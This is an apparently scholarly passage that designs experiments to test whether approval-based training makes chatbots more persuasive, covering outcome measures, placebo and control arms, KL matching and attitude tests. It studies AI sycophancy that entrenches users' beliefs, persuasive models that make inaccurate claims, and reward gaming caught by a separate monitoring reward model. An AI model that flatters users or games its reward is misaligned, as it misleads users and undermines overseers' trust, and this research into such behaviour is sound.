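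The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more useful. When told to persuade, the models used more logical appeals and much more framing, and the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. So a model's behaviour under a persuasion prompt is a poor guide to its everyday behaviour. An experiment on transfer could borrow this comparison from the audit and test every trained model with and without an instruction to persuade. Unlike the audit, it would use real people and measure their attitudes.

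Without an assigned stance, it is less obvious which direction of movement to count. If one person moves from 70 to 80 on an issue and another moves from 30 to 20, the average stays the same, but both now hold their original view more strongly. Researchers therefore need two measures of tendency. The first is movement toward a side they choose beforehand, such as the side the starting checkpoint's own answers favour. The second is movement toward whichever side each person already leaned to. Researchers should subtract the change in a control group from both measures, because people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has talked to them about the issue.

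### Whether informing people counts as persuasion

A chatbot that explains a policy clearly will change some people's minds, and many of them will welcome this. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers people facts and sound reasons they can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this distinction as contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence.

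Hackenburg and colleagues' results show why it is hard to separate the two. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions. This looks like informing people, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

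One argument for counting every change of belief is that researchers don't have to judge which changes are justified. On contested political issues, that judgment would depend partly on their own politics. A model can also mislead with true facts by leaving out the inconvenient ones. And if a single company's chatbot moves millions of people in the same direction, that affects public life even if each of them had a reasonable conversation.

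The reason to count only unwarranted change is that critics of approval training fear this kind of change. Under the broader definition, any training that improved a model's explanations would count as teaching persuasion, and a positive result would surprise few people. Such a result might even encourage developers to make their models less informative.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a way to distinguish kinds of influence without deciding who is right about each issue. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts. The organisers survey participants before and after. If talking to a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is benign.

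*DeliberationBench* tested the idea with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls, and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with a model, and the rest chatted about travel. The paper reports that the only system instruction for the policy discussions was not to reveal the model's name or company, so the experiment measured what the models tend to do without being told to persuade. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, both on US political issues (p = 0.02) and on rules for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern.

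Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political issues and 1.30 on the chatbot rules. These averages ignore direction, so they include the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice. They cannot be compared with the net persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

Participants rated the six models differently, with DeepSeek V3.1 scoring well for accuracy and enjoyment and GPT-5 scoring lower on most questions. Yet the models did not differ significantly in how they changed beliefs. A model can apparently be better liked without being more influential, although models from different companies differ in far more than approval training. The spread of opinion also grew slightly after the conversations, whereas it had shrunk in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. The agreement account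 would predict an increase, but this one was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

In a transfer experiment, researchers could check whether the extra opinion change from approval-trained models also follows the polls. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, since flattery could lead a person to the same view as careful discussion. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may change beliefs in quite different ways. The polls are also all American, date from 2019 to 2023, and depend on someone's choice of briefing materials.

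Another check is to have models argue both sides of an issue. If approval training improves a model's arguments for and against a claim equally, the improvement cannot come only from informing people well, because fuller information would not support both sides.

It seems best to count every change of belief in the main result, and then report how much of that change looks warranted. Whether approval training changes beliefs is a factual question, which people can agree on even if they disagree about which changes are welcome.

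### The smallest effect that would matter

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, and a real effect may be too small to care about. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, therefore recommends choosing the smallest effect worth caring about and testing whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a finding of "no meaningful effect" is worthless if this threshold is too large and very hard to reach if it is too small. Researchers need to choose the threshold before they see the data, because afterwards they could pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

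*Making 'null effects' informative* reports that doctors treat 9 mm on a 100 mm scale as the smallest important difference in back pain, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better. Researchers could likewise look for the shift in opinion at which people start to say that a conversation changed their view. When Hewitt and colleagues asked their participants whether this had happened, 44% said yes.

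But this method suits a patient deciding on a treatment better than it suits public opinion, which can shift by an important amount without most individuals noticing. A threshold of 9 pp would also be far too high, because it is larger than the entire persuasive effect of the older GPT-4o. Approval training would have to more than double that effect to count as transfer.

Other ways of making a model more persuasive are a better guide to the threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that pretraining with ten times as much computation adds 1.59 pp. A threshold of 1 pp seems reasonable for ability, since it is a bit less than two thirds of that gain and over two fifths of the gain they found from choosing replies on open models. For tendency, 0.5 pp may be more appropriate because tendency affects everyone who uses the model, not just those who meet a propagandist.

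Researchers should not convert these figures directly into votes or donations, because, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes, effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond. Choosing the thresholds is still a matter of judgment, so researchers should ask people on both sides beforehand what result would change their minds.

In the worked example, the standard error is 0.4 pp, so a transfer effect of 0.9 pp has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.7, which excludes zero but includes the threshold of 1 pp. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that with results of this kind, researchers can claim only that there is an effect and that it might be large enough to matter. An interval of 0.1 to 0.7 would show a real effect that is too small to matter, and one of 1.1 to 2.7 would show an effect that is large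 enough.

### What each outcome would mean

In the table below, "up" means the whole interval lies above the threshold, and "not up" means the whole interval lies below it. Ability always means movement toward the assigned target stance. For tendency, the table separates movement toward the side the researchers chose beforehand from movement toward each person's prior view. A gain lasts if it is still above the threshold at a later measurement.

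| Ability | Tendency | Does the gain last? | For those who expect persuasion to transfer | For those who expect mainly agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up, toward the chosen side | Yes | Strong support: approval training increases influence with or without instructions | Strong evidence against their view |
| Up | Not up | Yes | Support, but the danger is mainly deliberate misuse | Wrong about ability; no sign that agreement hardens views |
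| Not up | Up, toward the chosen side | Yes | Partial support: the model influences people more, but is no better at arguing on request | Evidence against their view, since the model leads people instead of following them |
| Up | Up, toward the prior view | Yes | Right about ability | Right about everyday conversation |
| Not up | Up, toward the prior view | Yes | Evidence against transfer to assigned stances | Strong support, and a reason to worry about agreement |
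| Up on either measure | Up on either measure, or not up | No | Support for a short-lived effect, which could still matter just before a vote | Less reason to worry, even where their prediction was wrong |
| Not up | Not up | No gain to last | Strong evidence against any transfer large enough to matter | Right about ability; any extra agreement does not harden views enough to matter |
| Interval includes the threshold | Interval includes the threshold | Unknown | No conclusion | No conclusion |

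A rise in ability would count against the accuracy account only if it was as large for poorly supported stances as for well supported ones.

If people moved toward their prior views, a further experiment could test whether the model's agreement caused the shift. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that changes the reward as little as possible while preventing training from increasing sycophancy. Researchers could train new models with this penalty and see whether the shift disappeared. If it remained, something else in approval training would have to explain it, such as one-sided evidence that supports the user's view without openly endorsing it.

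## Training models that differ only in their reward

To measure the transfer effect, researchers would compare models trained from the same starting checkpoint with the same algorithm, prompts and number of steps. The models would differ only in how their replies were scored during training.

### Branching from one checkpoint

Dalmiere and colleagues took a single model through its usual training stages and tested it after each one. Each stage starts from whatever the previous one produced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that a single sequence therefore cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones.

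One study compared five training paths. Each began with supervised fine-tuning on survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. One path stopped there, and the others added direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

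All five paths exaggerated the more common opinions in the training data. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last and stronger when DPO came last, even though the two longest paths used the same methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves a model so confident that its sampled answers barely differ, which gives a later GRPO stage little to learn from. Running only the path with DPO and then GRPO could not have shown whether GRPO has mild effects in general or only after DPO.

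A model's starting point can also affect the results of later training. Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the lean from all of them, but DPO on balanced data left most of it in place. Models with the same final lean could also differ in how stable that lean was. When the researchers scaled back the changes from the last stage, 59% of answers flipped in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, against 13% in models that had started out neutral. The sizes of these effects may not apply to chatbots, because the models only picked options in multiple-choice questions. But a test of approval training faces the same problem, and branching every arm from one checkpoint avoids it.

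The best checkpoint is probably one that can hold a conversation but, unlike Kirk and colleagues' starting model, has had no preference training. Lambert notes that models that have been through a lot of RLHF can also be much harder to change. Hackenburg and colleagues made suitable checkpoints for another purpose when they fine-tuned a range of open base models on the same 100,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset.

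Two checkpoints that look equally capable can respond very differently to training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo, an open model whose developers release versions from throughout its training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After identical reinforcement learning for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A finding about approval training from one checkpoint may therefore be specific to that checkpoint, so researchers should repeat at least the main comparison on a second model family.

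### The five arms

| Arm | What earns reward | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | Nothing | The starting checkpoint was already this persuasive |
| Approval | High ratings just after reading | Approval training teaches persuasion |
| Considered judgment | High ratings after learning more | Training on any useful human feedback has the same effect |
| Placebo | Approval scores, shuffled among replies | The training procedure has the effect whatever it rewards |
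| Belief change | A predicted shift toward an assigned stance | The experiment could not have detected a gain |

In the approval arm, a reward model learns from ratings that people give right after reading an answer. The agreement account gets its fairest test if these people are users rating answers to their own questions. Researchers with enough money could add a second approval arm with paid annotators. In either case, they should check that people who did not provide the ratings prefer the trained model to the starting checkpoint. If they don't, the training has failed to raise approval, and the arm cannot show how training for approval affects persuasion.

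#### Considered judgment

A reward for correct answers only works for questions that have them, so using it as the comparison would mean either giving the arms different prompts or removing most everyday requests from every arm. A reward based on considered judgment avoids this problem. Raters see the same answers as in the approval arm, but first learn something that helps them judge, such as a fact-check result or what happened when somebody followed the advice.

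Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have already trained models this way in *RLHS*. Their chatbot advised customers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could look up the features. A larger language model played the customer, made a decision and gave a preference between two conversations. For one version of the chatbot, the simulated customer gave its preference straight after the decision, while for the other it was first told whether the product had the required feature. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on each set of preferences with DPO, then tested both versions on 200 people.

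| Reward based on | Rating straight after | Rating after learning the outcome | Benefit to the customer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate preference | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Preference after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings run from 1 to 5. The benefit is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price. The two chatbots differed only in the timing of the feedback used to train them. People liked them almost equally at first, but the one trained on immediate preferences led many more people to buy the wrong product.

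This result is not yet a difference in persuasion as defined here, because the participants had no prior opinion about the products and little choice but to believe the chatbot, their only source of information. Political questions also rarely have an outcome that researchers can reveal an hour later. For those, a rater could first read the best reply from the other side. This would be a weaker form of hindsight, needed only if the training included political prompts.

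The same raters could rate the answers both before and after receiving the extra information, as Liang and colleagues had people do in their human test. But people may stick to a rating once they have given it, so it would be safer to randomly assign each rater to rate either before or after. The two arms would then use the same answers and similar people.

#### The placebo

A placebo arm goes through reinforcement learning with rewards that carry no information. Researchers could score every reply with the approval reward model and then shuffle the scores among the replies to the same prompt. The rewards would have the same spread as in the approval arm, but a good reply would be no more likely than a bad one to receive a high score. Researchers could instead shuffle the ratings before training the reward model, but this is riskier because the reward model would fit any chance patterns that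 remained, such as a slight preference for long answers, and then reward them consistently.

The model trained on shuffled scores is worth testing on people because random rewards can have large effects, even though the changes they make to the model should largely cancel out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, by rewarding each answer at random with a probability of one half. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

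Random rewards seem to have strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training on any of the uninformative or misleading rewards, the model used code in about 90% or more of its answers. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, mostly gained little or got worse.

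Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to clipping, a step in GRPO that limits the size of each update and can favour what the model already tends to do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other is that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

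Neither rival explanation accounts for all of the results of Mao and colleagues. They used newly generated problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained two OLMo checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. With one set of answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With the other set, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The runs also varied widely. In the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%, so a single placebo run could be badly misleading.

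The instructions in the prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, and random rewards still raised accuracy in one run from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The placebo arm in a persuasion experiment should therefore use the same prompts and instructions as the approval arm.

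These experiments concern mathematics, and random rewards may not make a chatbot more persuasive. But they could plausibly make a chatbot that sometimes supports its points with many facts do so more often. Suppose the approval arm persuades people by 2 pp more than the starting checkpoint, and the placebo arm by 1.5 pp more. Comparing the approval arm only with the starting checkpoint would then attribute 2 pp to approval, four times its actual effect of 0.5 pp.

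#### The positive control

The last arm rewards belief change directly, to show that the experiment could detect a gain in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model for belief change is the closest precedent with real people, although they did not use it for reinforcement learning.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model, rewarding it whenever a simulated listener moved toward an assigned position. The model became significantly more persuasive, including to other simulated listeners that were not used in training, but they did not test whether it changed the minds of real people. A positive control should therefore learn from human data. Researchers should test it on issues that were absent from its training, because it might otherwise do well only by repeating good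 arguments it had memorised. Since the model would be designed to persuade, researchers would also face the ethical question of who may use it.

### Keeping the test out of the training

Chatbot users fairly often make requests such as "write a speech against the new bypass". People who rate the answers are largely rating how persuasive they are. If the approval arm trained on many of these prompts, a gain in persuasion would show only that practice helps. The researchers should remove requests for persuasion and questions about contested political issues from both the training prompts and the ratings used to train the reward model. They could then add a second approval arm that keeps them. The difference between the two arms would show how much of the gain came from practice, and the second arm would be closer to what developers do.

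Training can change a model's behavior even on topics removed from the training data, which is the effect a transfer experiment is meant to detect. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots only on shopping, yet the effects spread slightly to other tasks. On a sycophancy benchmark where lower is better, the starting model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate preferences 0.700, and the version trained with hindsight 0.667.

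Other spillovers could confound the comparison. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a politically slanted model's answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge or common sense. The small models picked up the slant, although none of the training questions asked for an opinion. If a language model wrote some of the training answers, its slant could pass to the trained chatbots in the same way and affect which side they nudge people toward. Every arm should therefore use the same written material.

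The people who rate answers should not take part in the persuasion test. A reward model learns its raters' tastes, so the trained chatbot might be unusually good at influencing them. Raters also read hundreds of answers and may guess what the researchers are studying or grow tired of the chatbot's style. The simplest solution is to recruit everyone at once and randomly assign each person to be either a rater or a participant. The two groups will then be similar, but the chatbot will not have been trained on the participants' ratings.

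### What it means to train two models equally

Researchers usually describe how far training has moved a model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting checkpoint. To calculate it, they let the trained model write many replies, ask how much more probable each reply is under the trained model than under the starting one, take the logarithm, and average the results:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\right]$$

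Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the starting checkpoint, and y is a reply written by the trained model. The result is averaged over prompts. Two identical models have a KL of zero. In the earlier example of the blunt and warm replies, training that raises the probability of the warm reply from 50% to 73% produces a KL of 0.11, and training that raises it to 88% produces a KL of 0.33.

Arms trained for the same number of steps can end up at different distances from the starting model. The placebo arm, for instance, may hardly move. Matching the arms on KL would ensure that the approval-trained model was not more persuasive merely because it had changed more. It would also make the arms more likely to have lost similar amounts of earlier knowledge. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL on a new task closely predicted how much a model forgot of its old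 ones (R² = 0.96).

However, KL is a crude measure of change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using it to compare different training algorithms. Some changes raise KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that two common reinforcement learning methods gained much less reward than picking the best of several replies, at every KL tested. Using one algorithm for every arm removes this difference between algorithms, but the rewards could still lead to different kinds of change. KL also depends on the prompts. Two models could be equally far from the starting checkpoint on recipes and spreadsheets, but at very different distances from it when asked to argue for a tax.

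Matching on reward gained means stopping each arm when its score has improved by the same amount. But a point from one reward model has no fixed relation to a point from another. Researchers could instead stop each arm when its average reply beats, say, 80% of the starting checkpoint's replies on that arm's own reward, but some rewards are much easier to raise than others. Arms matched on reward may also have moved different distances from the starting checkpoint. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that a stronger KL penalty let the model reach the same reward while moving less.

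The main comparison should be between models trained for the same number of steps, because researchers set that number directly, whereas KL and reward are partly results of the training. If approval is easy to learn and therefore changes a model quickly, that is part of the effect of approval training, and matching on KL would hide it. The arms should also have the same KL penalty, and researchers should rescale the rewards so that scores for the starting checkpoint's replies have the same spread in each arm. Otherwise, a reward with a wider spread would act like stronger optimization. Researchers should report every model's KL and reward, along with a secondary comparison of models at similar KL.

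Matching the arms on reply length as well could remove a real effect of approval training. Lambert attributes the wordiness of models trained with RLHF to raters' taste for longer answers, and a longer reply has more room for arguments, so approval training could make a chatbot more persuasive by making it say more.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest how much could be lost. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 2.29 pp more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. But length may not explain everything. Choosing replies for belief change added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation on open models, which at 0.30 pp per claim would account for only about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. That calculation assumes that the association between claims and persuasion is causal, which the study did not establish.

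To study length, researchers should leave it unrestricted in training and then give every model the same word limit in part of the persuasion test. Penalising length during training would change the training itself. In one comparison of DPO with and without such a penalty, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the penalty changed the relation between KL and answer quality but did not stop quality from declining as training went on.

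General ability raises the same problem. Chandna and colleagues found that approval training can make a model more accurate, and selecting only equally able models would discard any gain in persuasion that comes from the added accuracy. Researchers should report ability in every arm but not adjust the main result for it.

### Testing several points along a run

If approval training causes a gain in persuasion, more of it should usually cause a larger gain, at least for a while. Researchers can check this without training more models by saving each model at several points, for example after a quarter, half and all of the training steps, and testing how well each version persuades people. A rise in the approval arm would support the causal claim if the rise were absent, or clearly smaller, at the same points in the placebo and considered-judgment arms. Without those arms, a steady rise could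 be an effect of longer training alone.

The rise may not continue to the end. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a fixed reward model stood in for human judgment while a second, imperfect one supplied the reward. As KL grew, true quality first rose roughly with its square root and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL, researchers have described the curve as

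$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where G is the gain in true quality and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when ln d = a/b − 1. Beyond that point, the model is still improving its score but is doing so by exploiting the reward model's errors.

People's real approval of a model could peak halfway through training. Testing only the final model would then underestimate what approval training can do. It might also find a persuasive model that people no longer like, which would be evidence about a faulty reward model rather than about approval. Persuasion could peak earlier or later than approval, and nobody has measured this. Researchers should plot persuasive effect against both the number of training steps and the approval that new human raters give.

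All the saved versions from one training run share the same random seed, so even a smooth curve through them is evidence from only one run. Results vary between runs. When *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty across many runs, the relation between KL and final reward was irregular enough to suggest considerable noise in the training. Researchers can also set a dose without further training by adding steering vectors to a model's internal activity while it is answering.

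### Open models or a laboratory's own

Researchers control the whole procedure when they use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They can choose a checkpoint from before any preference training, publish their code and ratings, and let others repeat the work. OLMo is especially suitable because its training data is also public, so researchers can search it for persuasive writing.

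The drawback is the amount of computing required, which limits the size of the models. Each of Chandna and colleagues' training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model with long inputs took eight A100 processors about three days. One such run for each of the four trained arms would take 96 processor-days, and every arm needs several runs. A well-funded university group could manage that. The developers of OLMo continued a single reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model for 21 days on 224 processors, or about 4,700 processor-days. Only a company or a government institute could realistically do several runs per arm at that scale.

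Results from small models might also not hold for large ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, choosing replies for belief change helped open models far more than commercial ones, so approval training might add less to a model that already argues well. It could also add more, since working out what each person wants to hear may require a very capable model.

A laboratory could test this on the kind of model people use, with real user feedback and its actual training methods. But comparing the models it has already released would not be enough. Among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way, a tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with 1.83 percentage points more persuasion. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the figure was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). The undisclosed differences in later training were large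 enough to obscure even the effect of scale. Like a university, a laboratory would have to train new models from a single checkpoint, in its case an internal one, and vary only the reward.

Outsiders could not inspect or rerun most of that work, and the company would have an interest in the result. It would probably be best to develop the method on two families of open models, publish everything, and then ask a laboratory to repeat the approval, considered-judgment and placebo arms at full scale. Outside researchers could fix the analysis in advance and run the human test on models labelled only by code.

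### When training goes wrong

A training run can fail in ways that look like a finding about persuasion. Missing context, such as the cut-off stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment, can go unnoticed until the trained model's answers look odd. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to each problem, passed it through the code that shortens inputs, and counted how often the marker was still there. Any experiment could use this simple check. Researchers can also give a few people exactly the text that the reward model receives and ask them to rate the answers. If they cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the reward model probably can't either.

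Collapsed answers are easier to spot in multiple-choice questions than in conversation. A collapsed chatbot might open every reply the same way or use one argument whatever the issue. Researchers can sample a few dozen replies to each prompt and measure how varied they are, starting with the checkpoint from before training. The placebo arm needs this check too because, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards combined with clipping mainly change how varied a model's output is. Less variety could make a chatbot more consistent or more tedious, and either might affect persuasion.

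An arm could look unpersuasive only because its chatbot refused to argue. Lambert recalls that early chat models sometimes refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. A chatbot could also refuse to argue for stricter immigration rules because the topic sounds sensitive. Researchers should count refusals in every arm before recruiting participants. Once the test is run, the main analysis should still include participants whose chatbot refused. Refusals will be more common in some arms and on some issues, so dropping those participants would undo the random assignment.

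Reward gaming is visible when the training score keeps rising but new human ratings do not. Researchers can also get a warning without collecting new ratings, by splitting the original ratings in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They use one to supply the reward and the other only to monitor training. Lambert describes an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic, in which improvements on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples.

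Researchers should define a failed run in writing before they measure persuasion, and apply the same definition to every arm. Otherwise they might discard runs because they dislike the results. Sycophancy should not count as a failure. Lambert lists it as a common sign of over-optimization, and a developer would want to fix it, but in this experiment it is a possible effect of approval training.

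## Measuring attitude change separately from satisfaction

Once researchers have trained the models, they need a test of people's beliefs that doesn't also measure how much they liked the chatbot. Approval training should increase liking even if it doesn't make the models more persuasive.

### The test conversation

The usual design, in which people rate a stance before and after a conversation, is a good starting point. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the attitude score was the average of three ratings on one issue, so it depended less on how someone read a single sentence. Conversations ran for 2 to 10 turns (a turn is one message from each side), and participants could stop after the second. The 2026 experiments reused this protocol with small changes, and their typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.

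In a transfer experiment, software would randomly assign each arriving participant to one of the trained models. Participants would know they were talking to an AI, but not which model.

A control group would again chat about something neutral, so that researchers can subtract changes that any conversation might cause. The transfer effect does not depend on this group, because it is the difference between two persuasive effects measured against the same control average, which cancels out. Researchers still need the control group to measure how persuasive each model is and to tell whether a conversation strengthened people's existing views.

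Questions about satisfaction should come after the second attitude rating, because people who have just praised a chatbot's arguments may feel obliged to report that the arguments moved them. In the 2025 study, participants rated their attitude for the last time, explained any change in writing, and only then answered questions about the conversation. This order keeps the satisfaction questions from influencing the attitude score, but the attitude rating can still influence the satisfaction score, since people who notice that they have changed their mind may rate the chatbot higher for it. To avoid this, researchers can measure satisfaction in separate participants who have the same conversations but skip the second attitude rating. They should also remove thumbs-up buttons from the test, because clicking one is a satisfaction rating made before the second attitude rating.

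A likeable chatbot might also keep more people in the experiment. If participants who find a chatbot irritating tend to leave before the final rating, and these are also the people it failed to persuade, an unpleasant chatbot would look more persuasive than it is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants left without giving a final answer, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between conditions. The researchers checked their results with Lee bounds, which remove either the most or the least persuaded people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share. In 2025 they had used a simpler check, assuming that everyone who left had not changed their mind. A transfer experiment could use both checks.

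Researchers should not adjust the main result for the number of turns, for the same reason they should not match the arms on reply length. People may talk longer with a chatbot they like and so hear more arguments.

### Why the target stance must be random

In a test of ability, researchers tell each model which side to argue for. It is tempting to have every model argue in favour of the statement, so that a higher rating always means success. But this can make a model that only strengthens people's existing views look persuasive. A simple equation separates the two effects:

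$$\text{change} = a + t\,d + r\,s + \text{error}$$

Here d is +1 if the target stance is to agree with the statement and −1 if it is to disagree, and s is +1 if the person began on the agreeing side and −1 if they began on the disagreeing side. The constant a is any shift that everyone shows. The number t measures persuasion, which is how far people move toward the target wherever they began, and r measures reinforcement, which is how far they move toward their own side whatever the target.

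Suppose that 70% of participants already agree with the statement. The chatbot cannot persuade anyone, so t = 0, but it is so agreeable that everybody moves 4 points further toward their own side, so r = 4. Let a be zero. If the target is always "agree", the average change is

$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times (-4) = 1.6$$

The chatbot appears to have a persuasive effect of 1.6 percentage points (pp). Subtracting the control group's change does not correct this, because people who chat about a neutral topic receive no reinforcement on the issue. Comparing two models does not correct it either if one reinforces more than the other. With r = 1, a comparison model would show a change of 0.4 pp. The estimated transfer effect would then be 1.2 pp, above the 1 pp threshold suggested earlier for ability, even though neither model can persuade anyone.

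Randomising the target for each participant solves the problem. The model then argues for the statement with half of the people on each side and against it with the other half. People whose own side matches the target move 4 points toward it, the others move 4 points away from it, and the average is zero. If the chatbot could also persuade, with t = 2, the two figures would be +6 and −2. Their average is 2, which is t, and half the difference between them is 4, which is r, so the same conversations measure both persuasion and reinforcement. The constant a drops out because it counts toward the target for half of the participants and against it for the rest.

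Always assigning the side a person opposes would work less well because it measures t − r. The agreeable chatbot in the example would then seem to drive people away from its position.

Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this differently in 2025. Their models always argued for the stated position, but the researchers balanced liberal and conservative positions across the set of issues and chose the first ten positions partly because public support for them was moderate. If about half of the participants begin on each side, reinforcement nearly cancels out. That is good enough for measuring effects of around 10 pp, but an experiment looking for a difference of 1 pp can tolerate much less error.

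### When the model has no target

A test of tendency has no target to randomise. One measure proposed earlier, movement toward the side that the starting checkpoint favours, uses the same direction for every participant. If the checkpoint tends to favour popular positions, reinforcement of the majority view will again look like persuasion.

The solution is to give the two sides equal weight. Let C₊ be the average change among people who began by agreeing and C₋ the average change among people who began by disagreeing. Researchers subtract from each the change among similar people in the control group. Then

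$$\text{shift toward agreement} = \frac{C_+ + C_-}{2}, \qquad \text{reinforcement} = \frac{C_+ - C_-}{2}$$

In the example, C₊ is 4 and C₋ is −4, so the shift is zero and the reinforcement is 4, however many people agreed at the start. The control group's change should be subtracted separately for each side, because extreme ratings drift toward milder ones, which looks like negative reinforcement. If reinforcement is −2 in the control group and +1 in the chatbot's group, the chatbot's real reinforcement is 3 points.

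Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Researchers can cancel this out by showing half the participants a reversed wording, such as one that opposes a ban instead of supporting it.

Reinforcement need not be equally strong on both sides. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The user tells a chatbot which hypothesis they favour, and the chatbot replies with examples that it generates as if the hypothesis were true. The user does not know this and treats the examples as independent evidence. If h is a hypothesis, x₀ is the user's original evidence and x₁ is the chatbot's example, then, averaged over many users,

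$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid x_0, x_1)\right] = p(h \mid x_0)$$

The average belief does not move, even though each user becomes more and more certain over a long conversation of whichever hypothesis they happened to mention. Suppose that everyone starts out 70% confident in the first of two views. In this model, 70% of users mention that view and eventually become certain of it, a rise of 30 points. The other 30% mention the alternative and become certain of that, so their confidence in the first view falls by 70 points. These changes average out to zero, although everyone is now certain of one view or the other. Researchers should therefore report C₊ and C₋ themselves as well as the two combined measures.

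Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. When the chatbot offered random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of people found it, compared with 8.4% when it chose sequences that fitted their current guess and 5.9% when it behaved as usual. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic one. Dropout rates differed between groups, and policy questions lack the clear answer of a number puzzle. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can strengthen a belief even when nobody has asked it to flatter or persuade.

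### What people like and what they come to believe

Several recent experiments have varied how agreeable a chatbot is and measured both satisfaction and beliefs. They all used instructions rather than approval training to vary agreeableness, but they show how satisfaction and beliefs can change together or separately.

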